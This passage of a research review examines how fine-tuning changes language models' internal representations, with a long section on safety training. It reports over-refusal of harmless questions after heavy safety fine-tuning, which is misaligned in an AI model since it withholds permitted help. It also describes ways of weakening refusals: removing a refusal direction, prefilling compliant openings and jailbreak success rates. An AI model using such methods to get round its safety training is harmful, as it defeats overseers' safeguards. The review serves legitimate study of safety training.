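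Similarity scores also fall as a model keeps training on the same data. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million non-embedding parameters. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about who did what to whom, and after every epoch they measured each model's CKA similarity to its pretrained version. Scores stayed stable in the early layers but fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper ones. They did not vary the size of the dataset, and every epoch after the first reused the same examples, so any further fall came from additional updates alone.

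Fine-tuning runs with the same number of updates can still differ in what the model learns. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which the pretrained versions of Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B were fine-tuned on worked solutions to reasoning problems. For a fixed number of updates, both models scored better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions when they trained on fewer examples, each repeated more times. These results cover only test scores, so a similar comparison of hidden states would be valuable.

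The learning rate is another separate factor. In the image experiments of Hwang and colleagues, changing both the learning rate and the optimiser removed most of one model's loss of accuracy. A study that reports the number of examples but not the epochs, batch size and learning rate omits most of what determines how far the weights moved.

### Reversing an earlier round of training

Mehrafarin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on two tasks in sequence to see whether the second would cancel the effect of the first. It did for CoLA and SST-2, in either order, with probe results roughly matching those of a model fine-tuned only on the second task. The two datasets differ in size by a factor of about eight, but both had fairly modest effects on the probe results.

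Fine-tuning on QQP had a different effect from fine-tuning on MRPC. Both datasets are used to train models to recognise paraphrases, but QQP is a hundred times larger. When a model trained on QQP and then MRPC, the word-order probe still gave the result typical of QQP, even if the model had also trained on MRPC before QQP. QQP's effect also replaced MRPC's when the model trained on MRPC first and QQP second.

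In these experiments, "recovery" means only that the probes return to the values typical of the latest task, not necessarily to those of the pretrained model. None of the experiments tested whether an earlier behaviour came back. The result still suggests a concern for safety training, which often uses a small dataset after a much larger one. The relative size of two datasets is also central to a theorem about the "elasticity" of language models, which concerns the undoing of safety training.

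### How much fine-tuning data the pretrained start replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining replaces when a model learns to predict Python code. They trained transformers of many sizes from random weights on Python alone, and trained others on 24 billion characters of English text before the same Python. For each pretrained model they looked up how much Python a from-scratch model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. The amount beyond what the pretrained model had seen is the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When fine-tuning data were scarce, it followed a simple formula:

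$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. Dividing by $D_F$ gives an approximate multiplier, the factor by which pretraining stretches the fine-tuning set:

$$\frac{D_T}{D_F} = \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{D_F^{\,1-\alpha}}$$

For pretraining on text, $k$ is 19,000, $\alpha$ is 0.18 and $\beta$ is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, $N^{\beta}$ is about 774 and $D_F^{0.82}$ is about 31,000. The multiplier is therefore about 470, and pretraining is worth about 140 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues give a factor of about 1,000 for the same case in a figure. The formula is a single fit across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in data, so it can easily be off by a factor of two for any one case.

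Ten times more fine-tuning data divides the multiplier by $10^{0.82}$, or about 6.6. In the example, it falls from 470 to 72 with 3 million characters and to 11 with 30 million. $D_T$ itself rises by about half with each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data, but it becomes a smaller share of everything the model has to learn from. A larger model benefits more from the same pretraining, and ten times the parameters raise the multiplier by a factor of 2.4.

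The content of the pretraining data changes these numbers. When half of it was code in languages other than Python, $k$ rose to 210,000, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096 and $\beta$ stayed the same. The multiplier in the example is then about 1,800. It also shrinks faster as the amount of Python increases, falling by a factor of 8 with each tenfold increase.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, extended this work to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and five kinds of data. He fine-tuned 15 checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fitted the loss $L$ as

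$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, and $E$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. (The exponents are not the ones in the previous formula.) The constant $G$, the transfer gap, is what would remain of the bracket after unlimited pretraining. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia about a fictional world, whose facts no pretraining set could contain. Ten times more fine-tuning data removed about 13% of the reducible loss for the mathematics papers and 41% for the genome of a house cat. So the value of an additional example varies a lot with what it teaches, even within one model.

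Pretraining can also hurt performance when there is a lot of fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million parameters, reached a lower loss from random weights than from pretrained ones once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. They call this ossification, meaning that the pretrained weights seem to adapt poorly to new data. They describe when it happens using $D(N)$, the amount of Python that brings a model of size $N$ within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Even with 10 or 100 times $D(N)$, the small pretrained models had a higher loss than those trained from random weights.

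In these small models, the starting point still mattered after a very large amount of fine-tuning, but it now made the result worse. Fine-tuning therefore did not override pretraining in the third sense, which would require the starting point to become irrelevant. The evidence is limited because Hernandez and colleagues kept training settings that suited training from scratch on text and did little tuning. They say that better settings might remove the effect, or that large models might not show it. Safety fine-tuning sets are in any case very small.

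Training on the smallest datasets in the study ended before the learning rate had finished its gradual initial rise, so those runs had a lower learning rate as well as less data. The transfer formula measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't identify which layers hold what the model learned in pretraining.

### Models above a billion parameters

Settling the matter for current models would require an experiment that varies the number of examples and the number of updates separately, in a model with several billion parameters, and measures every layer. The closest published comparison seems to be *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025). It covers more than 1,000 fine-tuned models, made from 12 pretrained ones with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ten training datasets covered instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks.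 Most runs used 1,000 examples, and three of the pretrained models also had runs with 20,000.

To compare these models, the researchers recorded the probabilities each one gave to the text of 1,950 test questions and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. The models grouped almost perfectly by the pretrained model they came from and only weakly by fine-tuning data. Those fine-tuned on 20,000 examples lay somewhat further from the centre of the map than those fine-tuned on 1,000, but were not consistently more accurate. This is consistent with the pretrained model having more influence than the fine-tuning data at these data sizes, but the map is based on outputs, not hidden states. The projection method, t-SNE, also preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances, so the distance from the centre doesn't measure how much more the larger datasets changed the models.

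Training on more examples also means more updates. Under the standard recipe of ten epochs in batches of 32, 1,000 examples give about 310 updates and 20,000 give 6,250. But Harada and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in these runs, which removes one complication.

They also compared layers, but examined hidden states only in the runs with 1,000 examples. For those runs, they estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of the representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. Fine-tuning hardly changed it in the lower half of the network but raised it from about 60% of the way up. The weights changed most near the output, but the size of the change best predicted accuracy gains at about 60% of the way up. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the middle layers matter. Updating only a middle block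 gave better results on grade-school mathematics than a standard method did. Neither finding shows how this pattern across layers would change with twenty times the data.

Other work on larger models also varies the amount of data, but measures how well the models answer questions from memory. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports on five language models fine-tuned on between 60 and 1,920 facts in question form. Their performance improved up to 240 examples and then generally declined. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model had already known the facts in the training set. The number of examples alone therefore doesn't determine whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or disrupts it.

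*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) presents a method for choosing the fine-tuning examples that should disturb a model's other behaviour least. In five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the 15% of the data chosen this way changed output probabilities on unrelated text 31% to 60% less than fine-tuning on all of it. Both the choice of examples and the smaller amount of data could have contributed. In three of the five models, a different way of choosing 15% led to even less change, so the smaller amount may account for a good part of the reduction.

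Measuring a model frequently during a single run takes less compute than training a separate model on each amount of data. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a design that includes a set of harmful requests and compares hidden states with the starting model's after every 400 examples. This shows how quickly the model changes, but it doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates, because both increase together.

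### Supervised and reinforcement training

The training method also affects how far a model moves. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses that someone else wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores for the model's own. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)\big],$$

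where $\pi$ is the model, $\pi_\beta$ is the outside source of responses, and $A$ is positive for responses that score better than the model's average and negative for worse ones.

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that was already instruction-tuned. Both methods used the same prompts, which covered mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The supervised answers for the first two tasks came from larger models. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to others the model gives to the same prompt. For models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, the paper compares representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. Their similarity, measured by the local version of CKA, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised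 fine-tuning.

This gap is large, but it isn't broken down by layer. The models were also matched only on accuracy, so their learning rates and numbers of updates could still differ. The search for good settings tried learning rates up to 0.00009 and one or two epochs for supervised training, and learning rates up to 0.00005 and one epoch for reinforcement learning. Some of the additional drift could come from these settings.

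The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning works with responses the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly with probability 0.6, correctly in one wording with probability 0.3 and correctly in another with probability 0.1. Rewarding every correct answer equally, in the idealised case, removes the wrong answer and scales up the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning on answers that all use the rarer wording would push that wording towards a probability of 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, shows how different these outcomes are. From the original model to the first result it is

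$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92,$$

and to the second it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Both models now answer correctly every time. *RL's Razor* includes a proof that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the correct solution with the smallest such divergence.

To test this explanation, the researchers separated two differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, and it usually also lowers the probability of bad ones. They tried a version that learned only from the model's own correct responses, and an offline method that learned from other models' responses, good and bad. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like supervised fine-tuning, so the difference came from whose responses the model learned from. In a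 small image network, they also constructed supervised labels with the smallest possible divergence, and training on these disturbed an earlier task even less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training therefore doesn't have to change a model much if its target responses are close to what the model would already produce.

*PRISM* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning leaves representations relatively intact. In three models, layer-by-layer CKA scores comparing representations before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 on mathematics problems, Wikipedia and web text. Mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that Olmo 3 also went through, changed one model far more, lowering the CKA of its final layer to about 0.63 on mathematics problems and 0.89 on ordinary text. Mid-training usually involves enormous amounts of data, so the difference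 may be due to the amount of data as much as the training method. Even a CKA of 0.998 doesn't rule out a small but important change.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to examine such changes in finer detail, following one fixed dictionary of features through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. The changes were gradual and mostly affected about ten features, many of them related to formatting and the layout of reasoning. The largest change in a feature's average activation rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Because hidden states in many transformers also grow with depth, and the raw figures do not correct for this, the rise may not reflect the familiar pattern of larger changes in later layers.

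Some comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start the two methods from different checkpoints. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning started from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment measures the effect of adding reinforcement learning as a second stage.

Constraining supervised training can also reduce the drift. According to *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), supervised fine-tuning shifted the directions that represent several safety-related concepts and made those concepts harder to separate, while reinforcement learning largely preserved them. Supervised training with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model fell between the two. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) restricts how the weights may change. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct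 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it usually kept the average hidden state closer to the starting model's than standard fine-tuning did. That measure detects only a shift of the whole set of representations, a change that CKA ignores.

The choice of number format can also affect the comparison. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. *RL's Razor* traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse to record very small updates. Models trained with 32-bit numbers performed just as well, and the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

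If the explanation based on a model's own responses is right, the source of the refusals could matter as much as their number. With the same number of examples and updates, refusals that a model wrote itself, filtered for quality, should change its representations less than the GPT-3.5-turbo refusals that Bianchi and colleagues used. The reinforcement learning experiments in *RL's Razor* did not include refusals, so this prediction still needs a test.

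## Safety fine-tuning compared with other fine-tuning, layer by layer

To test whether safety data changes a model differently from other data, Ruhaan Chopra fine-tuned copies of the same model on several tasks with the same recipe in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra concluded that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the paper's similarity scores show that a safety run changed the model most near the output, as the other tasks did.

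### Four tasks in one small model

Chopra trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B IT, an instruction-tuned model with about a billion parameters and 26 layers. The safety examples came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests with safe responses. The other tasks were GSM8K, MultiNLI (the inference task called MNLI in the BERT studies) and writing calls to software tools in a fixed format. Every task had 2,000 examples except tool calling, which had 50.

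At layers 7, 13 and 22, Chopra compared each token's hidden state with the starting model's. The raw cosine compares the two vectors directly, while the sparse cosine compares their features in a sparse autoencoder. This autoencoder has 262,144 entries, was already available for the starting model, and stayed fixed throughout.

| Fine-tuning data | Raw cosine at layers 7, 13, 22 | Sparse cosine at layers 7, 13, 22 |
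|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, 2,000 examples | 0.998, 0.996, 0.980 | 0.898, 0.883, 0.707 |
| GSM8K, 2,000 examples | 0.996, 0.993, 0.968 | 0.894, 0.909, 0.708 |
| MultiNLI, 2,000 examples | 0.996, 0.992, 0.960 | 0.874, 0.830, 0.557 |
| Tool calling, 50 examples | 0.999, 0.995, 0.976 | 0.949, 0.957, 0.873 |

The safety run changed layer 22 less than any other run, including the one with only 50 examples, when the change was measured by raw cosine. But when it was measured by sparse cosine, the safety run changed that layer about as much as mathematics training did and more than twice as much as tool calling did.

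The two measures can differ this much because hidden states often share a large component. Suppose a hidden state changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The raw cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. If a sparse autoencoder subtracts the shared 10 and has one feature for each of the other coordinates, the features change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The autoencoder also sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so a slight change in the hidden state can switch a feature off.

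Chopra takes the low sparse scores as evidence of substantial change that the raw cosine hides. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't control for the autoencoder's sensitivity. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original hidden states would show how far the sparse cosine falls from a meaningless change. If noise also brought it down to 0.7, the safety run's score would be weak evidence about which features the training targeted.

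Most of the change came early in training. The next table gives the share of the final change at layer 22 that was present after 400 of the 2,000 examples, with change measured as 1 minus the cosine.

| Fine-tuning data | Share by raw cosine | Share by sparse cosine |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 80% | 81% |
| GSM8K | 78% | 71% |
| MultiNLI | 73% | 59% |

The raw scores have only three decimal places, so the difference between 80% and 78% is within rounding error. The sparse scores differ more clearly, and by that measure the safety run levelled off fastest. This may be because refusals are uniform, so later examples repeat much of what the model learned from the first few hundred. However, each task had only one run, and nobody has checked how much these shares vary with the random seed.

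### The claim that safety training acts early

The sparse scores provide no evidence that safety training changes early layers more, relative to later ones, than other fine-tuning does. In the safety run, the change at layer 7 was 35% as large as the change at layer 22, compared with 36% for GSM8K, 28% for MultiNLI and 40% for tool calling. Measured by raw cosine, the ratio was 10% for both the safety run and MultiNLI.

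Chopra bases the claim on a separate analysis of which features switch on or off. Chopra takes the difference between each token's hidden states before and after training, and finds the main directions along which these differences vary, keeping enough directions to account for 90% of the variance, up to a limit of 50. Chopra then moves 500 of the original hidden states a short way along each direction and counts the features that switch. An outlier is a direction whose count is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For each outlier, Chopra lists the ten features that switch most often.

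The safety run had 30 such features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3. The ratios for the other tasks were 1 for MultiNLI, 0.5 for GSM8K and 0.2 for tool calling. But the analysis lists ten features for every outlier direction, so these ratios only compare the number of outliers at each layer. The safety run had three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The ratios don't measure how many features changed at either layer, or by how much.

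Even the three outliers may come from the selection rule. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89.3% of the variance in the safety run, so reaching 90% probably took only a few more. If the analysis kept three directions, none could have passed the test, because the largest of three numbers is never more than 1.41 standard deviations above their average. When no direction passes, the rule takes the five with the most switches, which here would mean all three. This would also explain why the count at layer 7 was three with each of the three autoencoder sizes Chopra tried. This explanation fits the published numbers well, but it is a conjecture because the paper does not report how many directions it kept.

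The feature descriptions also give little support to the claim. A language model sorted them into seven categories and put only 2 of the safety run's 30 features at layer 7, and none of its 10 at layer 22, in the safety category. Most were about reasoning, formatting or code.

### Separating a change in safety from a change in general

Chopra's starting model had already been through instruction tuning, and the experiment used only WildJailbreak's openly harmful requests, not the disguised ones. The model probably refused most of these requests already, which may explain why the safety run changed its hidden states so little. The result also comes from a single small model.

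The inputs also differed, because Chopra measured each run on held-out examples from its own task. The safety score comes from harmful requests and the GSM8K score from mathematics problems. Merchant and colleagues had found that fine-tuned BERT models changed more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia, and the size of that gap could easily vary between tasks. Measuring all four models on the same texts would remove this problem.

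*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a way to compare the effect on harmful and harmless requests within one fine-tuned model. At each layer, it divides the change on one set by the change on the other:

$$r_{\text{CKA}} = \frac{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the layer changed equally on both sets. The fine-tuning in this study weakened safety instead of adding it. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26, peaking at 2.27 in layer 23. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it was highest in layers 15 to 19, where it ranged from 1.25 to 1.50. So the change specific to harmful requests was not concentrated in the earliest layers of either model.

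The ratio can exceed 1 even if fine-tuning changes the representations of harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. CKA measures a change relative to how much the inputs differ from one another, so if harmful requests resemble each other more than harmless ones do, the same absolute change lowers their CKA further. Computing the ratio with the same requests on a model fine-tuned on something unrelated to safety would give a baseline.

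The same study also trained two kinds of probe. The first tested whether a request was harmful. It still reached an accuracy of 0.98 in both models after fine-tuning, so the models could still distinguish harmful requests. The second tested whether the model would refuse or comply. Its accuracy fell at every layer to what it would get by always guessing the more common answer, which means the hidden states no longer predicted a refusal.

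### How a small weight change can single out unsafe requests

Jain and colleagues used an artificial language so that they could fully control the training stages before safety training. Their transformer had six layers and about three million parameters. They applied supervised safety training, DPO or unlearning to separate copies of one instruction-tuned checkpoint, which let them isolate what safety training added.

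They looked mainly at the first weight matrix of the MLP in the last two layers. Let $W$ be this matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that safety training makes to it. For an input vector $a$, the output changes from $Wa$ to $Wa + \Delta W a$. They found that $\Delta W$ had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones, and that $\Delta W a$ lay mostly in the left null space of $W$, the directions that $W$ cannot produce.

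A two-dimensional example shows why this combination is useful. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the second coordinate of the input is 1 for unsafe requests and 0 for safe ones. Before safety training, the safe input (1, 0) and the unsafe input (1, 1) both give the output (1, 0). Afterwards the safe input still gives (1, 0), but the unsafe one gives (1, 1). The second output coordinate was always zero before, so a later layer can use it as a signal to refuse without disturbing anything the model does with safe requests.

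The shape of the matrix partly explains the null-space result. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions, and a random direction would have about $\sqrt{576/768}$, or 87%, of its length outside them. The comparison with ordinary training is therefore more informative. When Jain and colleagues gave the same model further instruction training with no safety aim, the weight change lay much less in the null space than after safety training. This is one of the few controlled demonstrations that safety data can change a network differently from general data.

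As a result, the safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. To measure the separation, the researchers took the distance from each input's activation to the average unsafe activation and subtracted its distance to the average safe one:

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_U\| - \|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

This value is positive for inputs in the safe cluster and negative for those in the unsafe cluster. The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised training did. DPO also stretched the unsafe cluster along a single direction. By one measure, that direction accounted for 62% of the cluster's total spread, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

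The three versions' behaviour matched the separation of their clusters. At the larger of two learning rates, the kind of jailbreak that worked least well against DPO succeeded in 88.1% of attempts after supervised training, 31.5% after DPO and 27.1% after unlearning. The researchers also replaced $W$ with $W+\alpha\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Values above 1, which exaggerate the change, made the supervised version more resistant to jailbreaks, and it still followed safe instructions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the clusters alone because it shows that the weight change itself affects refusals.

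To test whether the mechanism exists in real models, Jain and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. They used 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests, each combining a task with an object. The chat versions separated the safe and unsafe requests into clusters. In Llama-2, the activations for unsafe requests had moved further out of their original space than those for safe requests, and the effect grew with depth.

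However, Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning alone, so this comparison has no equivalent of the control with ordinary instruction training. As the researchers acknowledge, it therefore combines the effects of instruction tuning and safety training. The real models show the same pattern as the artificial one, but the pattern can be attributed to safety data only in the artificial model.

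### How much of the concept of harm comes from pretraining

In the two-dimensional example, $\Delta W$ can pick out unsafe requests only because their input vectors already contain something that marks them as unsafe. If that marker comes from pretraining, safety training only has to connect it to a refusal, which could require a much smaller change than teaching the model what counts as harmful.

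Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, concluded that models learn to distinguish malicious requests from normal ones during pretraining. They trained simple classifiers to separate the two using the last token's hidden state, in pretrained and chat models from five families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer and above 95% after the first few layers, and it was about the same for pretrained and chat models.

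This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that only the chat version of Llama-2 had separate clusters. The two results could both be correct if pretraining supplies a small distinction and later training enlarges it, because a classifier can use a coordinate that is too small to form clusters. In the earlier four-input example, the harmful request (10, 1) is 10 units from the average harmful request, (0, 1), and about 10.2 units from the average harmless one, (0, −1), so $\tau$ is only about −0.2, even though the sign of the second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly. If safety training multiplied that coordinate by 10, $\tau$ would be about −12.

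More seriously, the classifiers may have detected vocabulary or style instead of harm. The malicious requests came from public test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Zhou and colleagues cite the chance-level accuracy before the first layer as evidence that their classifiers did not overfit. But at that point, the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the request. The first attention layer adds that information, and a classifier could then use any difference in wording between the two sets of requests.

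In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished Instruct model. At each checkpoint, they computed a harm direction at layer 15 by subtracting the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. They did this for harm in general and for seven categories, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

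The harm directions scored very high even at the first checkpoint, before any training. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early scores in some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum, so some other superficial cue must have survived the rewriting. The untrained network scored near chance only when the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, with the harmful content replaced. With these matched prompts, the score rose during pretraining, roughly as expected if the model gradually learned to represent harm.

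High classifier accuracy is therefore weak evidence that pretraining supplies a usable representation of harm, but other tests by Maruyama and Pace suggest that it does. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards, in a first stage that ran past step 900,000, also worked on later checkpoints, including those after fine-tuning. This test used the original prompts, so the same shortcuts could explain the result. A better test is to add a multiple of the direction to the finished model's hidden states and see whether its behaviour changes. While directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the output incoherent, those from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly but predictably.

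Directions from the fine-tuned checkpoints had a much stronger effect on refusals. The largest single change in the harm direction came between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint, and it persisted through the later stages. The directions for all seven harm categories shifted in nearly the same way, so the change wasn't specific to one kind of harm. We can't attribute it to safety data, which made up only a small part of the supervised set, because general instruction tuning may have reorganised the whole layer. The researchers chose layer 15 because it gave the best score in the finished model, and that choice may favour directions from late checkpoints.

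Pretraining seems to contribute less to refusing than to recognising harm. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with two models fine-tuned from it, Meta's Instruct version and Tülu 3, a separate supervised model. In each model, they computed a direction for truthfulness from true and false statements, and one for refusal from harmful and harmless requests. The truthfulness direction was very similar in all three models, but the pretrained model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the other two.

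They then removed a refusal direction from the hidden states while a model answered 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones. The table gives the share of responses that began with a refusal.

| Model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
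| Instruct | Tülu 3 | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Pretrained | 95% | 8% |
| Tülu 3 | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu 3 | Pretrained | 99% | 85% |

The pretrained direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction transfers poorly from pretrained to fine-tuned models, although in their own results, adding the pretrained direction made Tülu 3 refuse 85% of harmless requests. The pretrained model refused 21% of harmful requests without any safety training, perhaps because its training text included refusals. Some refusal therefore exists before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the representation that controls it much more than the one for truthfulness.

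The Tülu 3 direction worked well in the Instruct model, although neither model came from the other. Both started from the same pretrained weights, which may have led them to similar solutions, and their refusal data may also have been similar. To tell these explanations apart using models from two different pretraining runs, researchers would first have to align the models' representations, because their coordinates would not match.

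Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken distinctions that a model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already distinguish several kinds of moral language. Later training made language about care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and language about sanctity easier to separate in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it made all five kinds in the study harder to separate. The developers' training methods differ in many ways, so this comparison can't identify the cause, but it suggests that results from one family of models may not hold for others.

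### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers often call safety training shallow. They may mean that it depends on only a few layers, that it affects only the first few words of a response, or that it makes only a small change to the model. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) supports a version of the claim about layers. The method weakens or strengthens the weights of one layer at a time and counts how often the model refuses. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5. The search could not have found an important layer near the input because it began at the 11th layer. Earlier work had suggested that the layers below the 11th do not distinguish harmful requests. *SLDR* (2026) reports that strengthening a layer can make a model refuse more or less, depending on the layer.

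These experiments identify layers that refusal depends on in the finished model, but they don't show that safety training changed those layers most. Training could leave layer 13 almost unchanged and still make later layers depend on it. Likewise, the critical layers of Liu and colleagues need not be the ones that changed most.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses "shallow alignment" to describe a pattern in the model's output, in which safety training changes the probabilities of the first tokens of a response but leaves those of later tokens close to the pretrained model's. The paper attributes this to the training signal weakening along the response.

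The arithmetic of supervised training makes this plausible. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose a pretrained model gives a probability of 0.02 to starting its reply to a harmful request with "I". After "I can't help with", it may give 0.98 to "that", because such sentences usually continue that way. Training then pushes 49 times as hard on the first word (0.98) as on the later one (0.02). *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a theorem along these lines, covering supervised training and DPO for any fixed number of training steps. Under its assumptions, later positions start with a weak training signal, so the model's predictions there barely change and the signal stays weak. If someone supplies the first words of a compliant answer, the model may continue much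 as the pretrained model would.

A model could be shallow in this sense even if every layer had changed a lot at the first position of the response. We cannot tell from the output token probabilities how many layers contributed to them.

The raw cosine of 0.980 in Gemma supports the claim that safety training makes only a small change, as do the weight changes that Jain and colleagues describe as minimal. But the size of the change depends on the measure, and the sparse cosine for the same layer is 0.707. Chopra's scores are also averages over all the tokens in a text. If the cosine fell from 1 to 0.8 only at the position where the model begins its reply, the average over a 200-token text would fall by 0.001, the smallest difference those scores can show. To tell a small change from one confined to a few tokens, researchers would need to report a separate depth profile for each position in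 the response.

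## Small, targeted and adversarial safety data

Safety fine-tuning may change a model so little because safety datasets are usually small. These datasets also often cover a narrow subject and contain examples that developers chose because a model fails on them. A set of 500 disguised requests about hacking has all three properties. If fine-tuning on it changes a model's upper layers less than fine-tuning on 50,000 mathematics problems does, the comparison can't show which property is responsible.

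### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the number of safety examples. They trained for four epochs in batches of 128, so their 20,000 general instructions gave about 625 updates. Adding 2,000 safety examples raised this only to about 690, while the safety share of the data rose from zero to 9%. The large drop in harmful answers therefore came from the safety examples and not from longer training. Without safety data, 44 of the 50 LLaMA 7B responses to malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand were unsafe. General ability hardly declined. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% without safety data and 77.09% with 2,000 safety examples.

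The researchers deliberately kept the change to the weights small by putting rank-4 adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer. In LLaMA 7B, this gives about 2.1 million trainable parameters, or 0.03% of the model. Training so few parameters can turn many harmful answers into refusals, though the hidden states may still have changed a good deal.

Too many safety examples made the model needlessly cautious. With 2,000 of them, this happened on more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest, a test built from questions that only sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo.

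*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a much larger experiment on the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which also showed that a few safety examples help. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones made the model considerably safer, but it took up to 60,000 to push the model above 95% on a score that averages how often it declines harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The score may have kept improving for so long because it covers disguised requests, which Bianchi and colleagues left out of their tests.

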